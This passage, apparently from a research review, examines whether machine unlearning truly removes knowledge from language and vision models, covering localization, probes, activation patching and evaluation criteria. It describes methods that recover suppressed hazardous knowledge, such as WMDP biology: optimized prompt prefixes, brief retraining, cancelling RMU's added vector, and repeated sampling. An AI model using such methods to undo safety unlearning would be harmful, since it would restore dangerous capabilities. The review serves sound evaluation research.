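The best evidence for localization comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They looked for the stage of processing where a model retrieves a fact, rather than the weights that most affect its answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism. In Gemma-7B, these blocks were in layers 2 to 7.

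They then made models forget that basketball players play basketball, training different parts of the network with the same kind of loss. Causal tracing and attribution patching select components by their effect on the output. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Part trained | Forgotten fact, original prompt | Forgotten fact, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
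| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

On the original prompt, training the whole model worked as well as training the fact-lookup blocks. Training the fact-lookup blocks worked better when the question was changed to multiple choice, and its advantage was far larger over the two output-based methods than over training the whole model. Training random components is a poor control because the resulting model had barely forgotten the fact even on the original prompt. For that model, Guo and colleagues had reused the learning rate tuned for causal tracing.

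A separate experiment changed the sports that a model associated with individual athletes, then retrained the model on half of those athletes. Retraining restored about 20% of the forgotten answers for the other half after fact-lookup editing, compared with up to 63% when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit. But the paper's appendix describes training random components, and training without localization, as competitive on this test. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, may therefore be worse than not choosing.

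These results can be consistent with those of Lee and colleagues if the stage of processing matters but the exact weights within it don't. Lee and colleagues' right and wrong vectors were both scattered at random through the model, so each set probably covered every stage, while Guo and colleagues compared different stages.

Selection may also help by avoiding weights that retained knowledge needs, rather than by locating the unwanted knowledge. In image experiments, *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports more collateral damage when researchers chose channels only by their importance to the forget set than when they also considered the retain set. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also reports better trade-offs from selecting critical parameters, so the negative results don't rule out every selection rule.

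In a real model, a developer has to infer the location. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) proposes inferring it from pairs of hazardous and harmless prompts that are otherwise as alike as possible. The method replaces a module's activation on the hazardous prompt with its activation on the harmless one and measures how far the correct answer's lead over the alternatives falls. If the lead drops from 3 to 1, the module scores 2 for necessity. The reverse swap tests whether the module is sufficient. These swaps show which modules the answer depends on. Causal tracing is also meant to find such modules, but in the basketball experiment, editing the parts it selected left the fact available in another format.

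Localization therefore has less support than the overlap assumption. Some evidence favors training the stage that retrieves a fact, but little evidence shows that finding the exact weights improves the balance between forgetting and utility.

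## Tests of whether the knowledge is removed or only suppressed

Most of the localization experiments judged forgetting by a model's answers, which don't show whether the model lost the knowledge or just stopped expressing it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters, from suppression, which keeps information out of its outputs. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use "deletion" for cases where the representations of a class are gone from every layer, and "suppression" for cases where intermediate layers still contain them but the output masks them.

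A WMDP score near 25%, which is chance, is not enough on its own to tell whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Khoriaty and colleagues' Refusal Clamp brought Gemma-2-2B close to chance without changing any weights, so it removed nothing from the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had hardly seen the dangerous text, also scored at chance on one version of the test.

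### Copying features back from the original model

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on two sets of images with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They then made it forget one class with each of 12 methods. For that class, they selected 20 or 40 sparse autoencoder features. Switching these off in the original model lowered accuracy on the class by more than 80 points and barely affected the other classes. They then ran each image through both models and edited the same features in the unlearned one:

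new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

If a feature is at 0 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, the edit sets it to 20.

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was birds. The edit restored accuracy on birds to 100% after unlearning with random labels or SCRUB, and to as much as 96.3% after SalUn. Accuracy reached at most 48.3% after SSD and stayed at zero after EU-K, which resets some layers. The researchers conclude that most methods only suppress the knowledge.

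Their control weakens this conclusion, because the edit also restored accuracy to between 95.7% and 99.6% in a model retrained from the pre-trained checkpoint without the bird images. They plausibly attribute this to features that survive from pre-training, but the edit also copies the original model's evidence that an image shows a bird. It therefore tests whether later layers can use that evidence, not whether the unlearned model could have produced it. The zero for EU-K is ambiguous too, since newly trained layers may be unable to use the old model's features. None of the 12 methods trains activations towards a target as RMU does, so the experiment can't compare activation-based with output-based unlearning.

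### Features that no longer match the classifier

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) freeze the unlearned network and train a new linear classifier on its last-layer features, without copying anything from the original model. The training images cover every class, including the forgotten one. If the new classifier recognizes the forgotten class, the features still distinguish it. The study covers seven unlearning methods, mainly on ResNets. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class after unlearning one class.

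| Method | CIFAR-10, own classifier | CIFAR-10, new classifier | CIFAR-100, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 85.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 79.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 73.6 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Projection of representations | 0.0 | 61.8 | 67.0 |

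A network that never saw the class still scores 77.4% on CIFAR-10 with the new classifier, so a high score doesn't prove that knowledge survived. Features learned from other animals and vehicles are evidently good enough to recognize a new class. Networks unlearned with random labels or SalUn score 15 points above that baseline, which suggests that some knowledge of the class remains. On CIFAR-100, no unlearned network scores higher than one that never saw the class.

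The projection method, which removes directions from the representations, is the closest of these methods to activation-based unlearning. It has the lowest scores in the table, but gradient ascent nearly matches it. When the researchers used projection to unlearn three CIFAR-10 classes, the network's own classifier still recognized 57.4% of the images.

A further experiment by Gao and colleagues gives stronger evidence of suppression. When they trained only the final classifier on random labels, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero and accuracy on the others was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when they trained the whole network. A network can therefore pass the usual test with exactly the same features as the original. Gao and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions, gradient ascent reverses the classifier's weight vector for the forgotten class. In a well-trained network,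 this vector points in the same direction as the average features of the class. If the average is (1, 0) and the weight vector changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the score for the class drops from 1 to −1 with no change in the features.

Their remedy sets each class's weight vector to the average of that class's features, so training can't succeed by turning the vector away from them. With UNSIR, this reduced the new classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class from 85.3% to 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 91.8%. With random labels, the remedy mostly prevented forgetting, and the network itself still recognized 80.7% of the images it was meant to forget.

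### Generating answers from hidden states

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, carried out a similar test on language models. For each layer, they trained a separate copy of the model's output matrix to generate the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They used 80% of the questions for training and the other 20% for testing. The experiments covered three settings:

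- TOFU with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and RMU.
- The news part of MUSE with Llama-2-7B, unlearned with five output-based methods.
- The biology part of WMDP with Zephyr-7B, unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU.

In all three settings, these probes recovered information that the models' replies did not contain. On WMDP, the RMU model had the lowest multiple-choice score, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But the probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the other two. In Li and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, linear probes that had to pick one of four letters scored close to chance.

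Part of RMU's weakness here comes from the early layers, which it doesn't change. The larger problem is that Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the probes on most of the forget set but report no control showing what the probes would recover from a model that never learned the answers.

They also prove that an output can hide information that an activation contains. Suppose moving an activation in some direction adds 3 to every token's logit. The softmax cancels equal additions, so the output probabilities stay the same, but a new decoder could still read the position along that direction. More generally, under the theorem's assumptions about noise:

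information visible in the output ≤ ε² × variance of the signal

The signal is the average position along the direction for each sensitive answer, and ε measures how unevenly the direction changes the logits. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the signal, no matter how much the activation contains. The theorem proves that this is possible, but not that any of the tested methods works this way.

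Their proposed remedy, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), trains the model against such probes:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average probe loss

The probes learn to recover the forget text from several layers while the model learns to make their predictions worse. In the news experiment, verbatim recall after retraining was 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method built to resist retraining. Knowledge of the articles was 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM. PARS's scores are therefore 35% and 10% lower than SAM's, although the paper's introduction gives reductions of 61% and 19%. PARS added about two hours to the training time on each benchmark, and the researchers didn't test it on WMDP.

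### Measuring against a model that never learned the facts

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, build the missing control into their score. They start with the original model, which knows the TOFU facts, and replace its activations at one layer with those of a model trained without the facts. The log-probability of the right answer drops. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model and compare the two drops:

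erasure at a layer = drop with unlearned activations / drop with never-trained activations

They limit the ratio to between 0 and 1 and average it over layers, giving more weight to layers where the first drop is large. In one example, the drops at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299, so the erasure was 0.23. A simpler method, which decodes each layer with the original model's output matrix, gave an erasure of 1. Unlearning had apparently changed how the model encoded the answer, but later layers could still use it.

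They calculated the score for 150 models from eight methods. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not. The next table combines these scores with results from Reisizadeh and colleagues for the same Llama model and part of TOFU. The two teams trained their models separately. The last three columns give the percentage of questions for which a reply implied the right answer.

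| Method | Erasure score | One reply | One reply, after retraining | Any of 64 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 26.7 | – | 84.3 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 22.4 | 31.9 | 80.5 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 75.9 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 15.6 | 22.4 | 76.4 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 17.4 | 26.4 | 96.7 |
| PARS | – | 13.0 | 20.4 | 73.7 |

RMU falls between the output-based methods on erasure, which range widely from 0.25 for training the model to say "I don't know" to 0.87 for a form of self-distillation. All four methods fall short of the threshold. Evidently, changing activations directly doesn't guarantee deeper forgetting.

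RMU's score is hard to interpret, however, because an activation close to a random vector lowers the probability of the right answer in the patched model whether or not the knowledge remains in the weights. The score measures what later layers can recover from an activation, so it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed from the weights. RMU's result for 64 replies is also higher than the original model's, which is odd. PARS does slightly better than NPO before retraining and the same after it, which is far from the "perfect" forgetting that Reisizadeh and colleagues mention in their introduction.

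### The features that retraining would have selected

Unlearning can also leave a model without features that a retrained model would have. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) define features as the main patterns in how a model's activations vary across images. They count a retrained model's feature as missing if the unlearned models have no similar pattern, and an unlearned model's feature as extraneous if the retrained models lack it. They give stronger features more weight. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-100, removed 20 of the 100 classes and compared eight methods, with 20 random seeds for each.

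Some methods left the features close to the original model's, while others changed them greatly without bringing them closer to a retrained model's. None matched the retrained model's features well on the forget images, although most did well on the usual tests.

Two models that give identical outputs can still behave differently after further training if their features differ. Training the final layer on one image changes the output for another in proportion to the inner product of the two images' features, and that product can differ between the models. Dolgova and colleagues tested this by training new final layers on the retain images and half of the forget images. Models with a larger feature mismatch deviated further from a retrained model given the same additional training, except for the original model and one method that barely changed it.

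Missing features also reduced accuracy on a new task, recognizing flowers:

| Method | Missing features | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation unlearning | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Representation unlearning, the one method that explicitly modifies activations, scored better than every other method except influence unlearning. But influence unlearning hardly changed the original features, so a good score here is weak evidence of forgetting. Restoring the missing features in SalUn models recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not, which is better evidence that the missing features matter.

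Dolgova and colleagues also prove that deletion can require learning something new. In their example, a shortcut predicts the label in all the data. A more complex feature predicts the label in the retain data but the opposite label in the forget data, and the two effects cancel. A model retrained without the forget data therefore relies on a feature that the original model never learned. If the forget set is 1% of the data, unlearning with random labels leaves the shortcut about 50 times as strong as the complex feature, while under retraining that ratio tends to zero. The difference matters if the goal is to match retraining, as Yoon and colleagues would require. A developer who only wants to remove hazardous knowledge has less reason to care about features that retraining would have added.

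### Whether the test itself teaches the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that some tests teach a model the information that the evaluator then finds. They propose that an evaluation should add as little information as possible and test the model in the formats people will actually use.

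The first criterion rests partly on an experiment with Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU. After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the fictitious authors, the model did significantly better on held-out questions. It can't have been recalling facts about invented people, so it must have learned regularities in the questions. A model that has truly forgotten the facts could improve in the same way, and an evaluator would mistake this for recovered knowledge.

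Prompts can add information too. Earlier researchers had found a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's WMDP biology score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly what it takes to encode that many answers:

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, so it had no access to the answers to the other 1,290. In a second experiment, the researchers optimized a prefix on a small Llama model that had memorized the test. The same prefix raised the unmodified model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have supplied some answers, but it may also have helped the model use what it already knew.

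The evidence for the second criterion is stronger. With an optimized prefix, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when it had to write its answer. The comparison of RMU with NPO also depends on the answer format. In one test, the evaluators searched for short additions to the prompt that would produce the right answer. Both methods made such additions harder to find when the model had to choose a letter. When it had to write the answer, RMU made them harder to find for biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to make them easier to find than in the original model.

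Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information a tester may add, reporting results in several formats and using memorization as a strict test. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a much longer text, the model clearly still contains that text, but failing to find such a prompt is inconclusive.

Their first criterion affects the studies of hidden states to different degrees.

| Study | What the tester adds | Control that never learned the material |
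|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | the original model's features for each image | yes, but the test "restores" it too |
| Gao and colleagues | labelled images of the forgotten class | yes |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | 80% of the forgotten answers | none reported |
| Lee, Kim and Jo | the original model's other layers | yes, as part of the score |
| Dolgova and colleagues | half of the forget images, in the retraining test | yes |

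The criticism applies most directly to the probes on TOFU, where the regularities that Phi-1.5 learned could also help a probe. It doesn't affect the experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained only the final classifier, because that training leaves the features unchanged.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. This largely rules out the possibility that retraining simply taught the models the tested facts again. Retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from pre-training. Their results also suggest that tests such as TOFU, which use facts learned in a short fine-tuning run, may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

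By contrast, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained on the entire forget set in the main single-request test of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. A version of gradient ascent had lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and retraining raised it to about 77%. This recovery alone can't show that the knowledge had survived, because the model could have relearned it from the forget set.

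### Access to a served model and possession of the weights

Suppression may be enough for a model that people use only through a provider's service, which is the setting Li and colleagues designed RMU for. Users who can only send prompts and read replies can't train a probe on the activations or copy features from the original model.

The suppression still has to hold for every prompt and over repeated attempts. Results are mixed. Xu, Yue and colleagues found that prompt attacks and worked examples failed to restore models whose general abilities had collapsed along with the forgotten knowledge, even where further training succeeded, but such models would be of little use. In the TOFU experiments, for about three quarters of the questions or more, at least one of 64 replies contained the forgotten answer, whichever method the researchers used. Some of those correct answers may be guesses,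 since the researchers report no figure for a model that never learned the facts. A provider should still test more than one reply per question.

Anyone with a model's weights can change them or undo an intervention. Arditi and Chughtai largely undid RMU by cancelling the vector it adds. In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, cited by Feng and colleagues, a very small amount of training on retain text raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Retain text contains few of the hazardous facts, and guessing by answer length would score well below 62.4%, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

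For a model with public weights, a developer therefore needs evidence that forgetting survives further training. CIR and RepSelect have provided some evidence of this for lists of specific facts, but not for a whole field. A model that relearns the knowledge may still be safe to serve to users who can only prompt it, because further training usually recovers more than prompting does.
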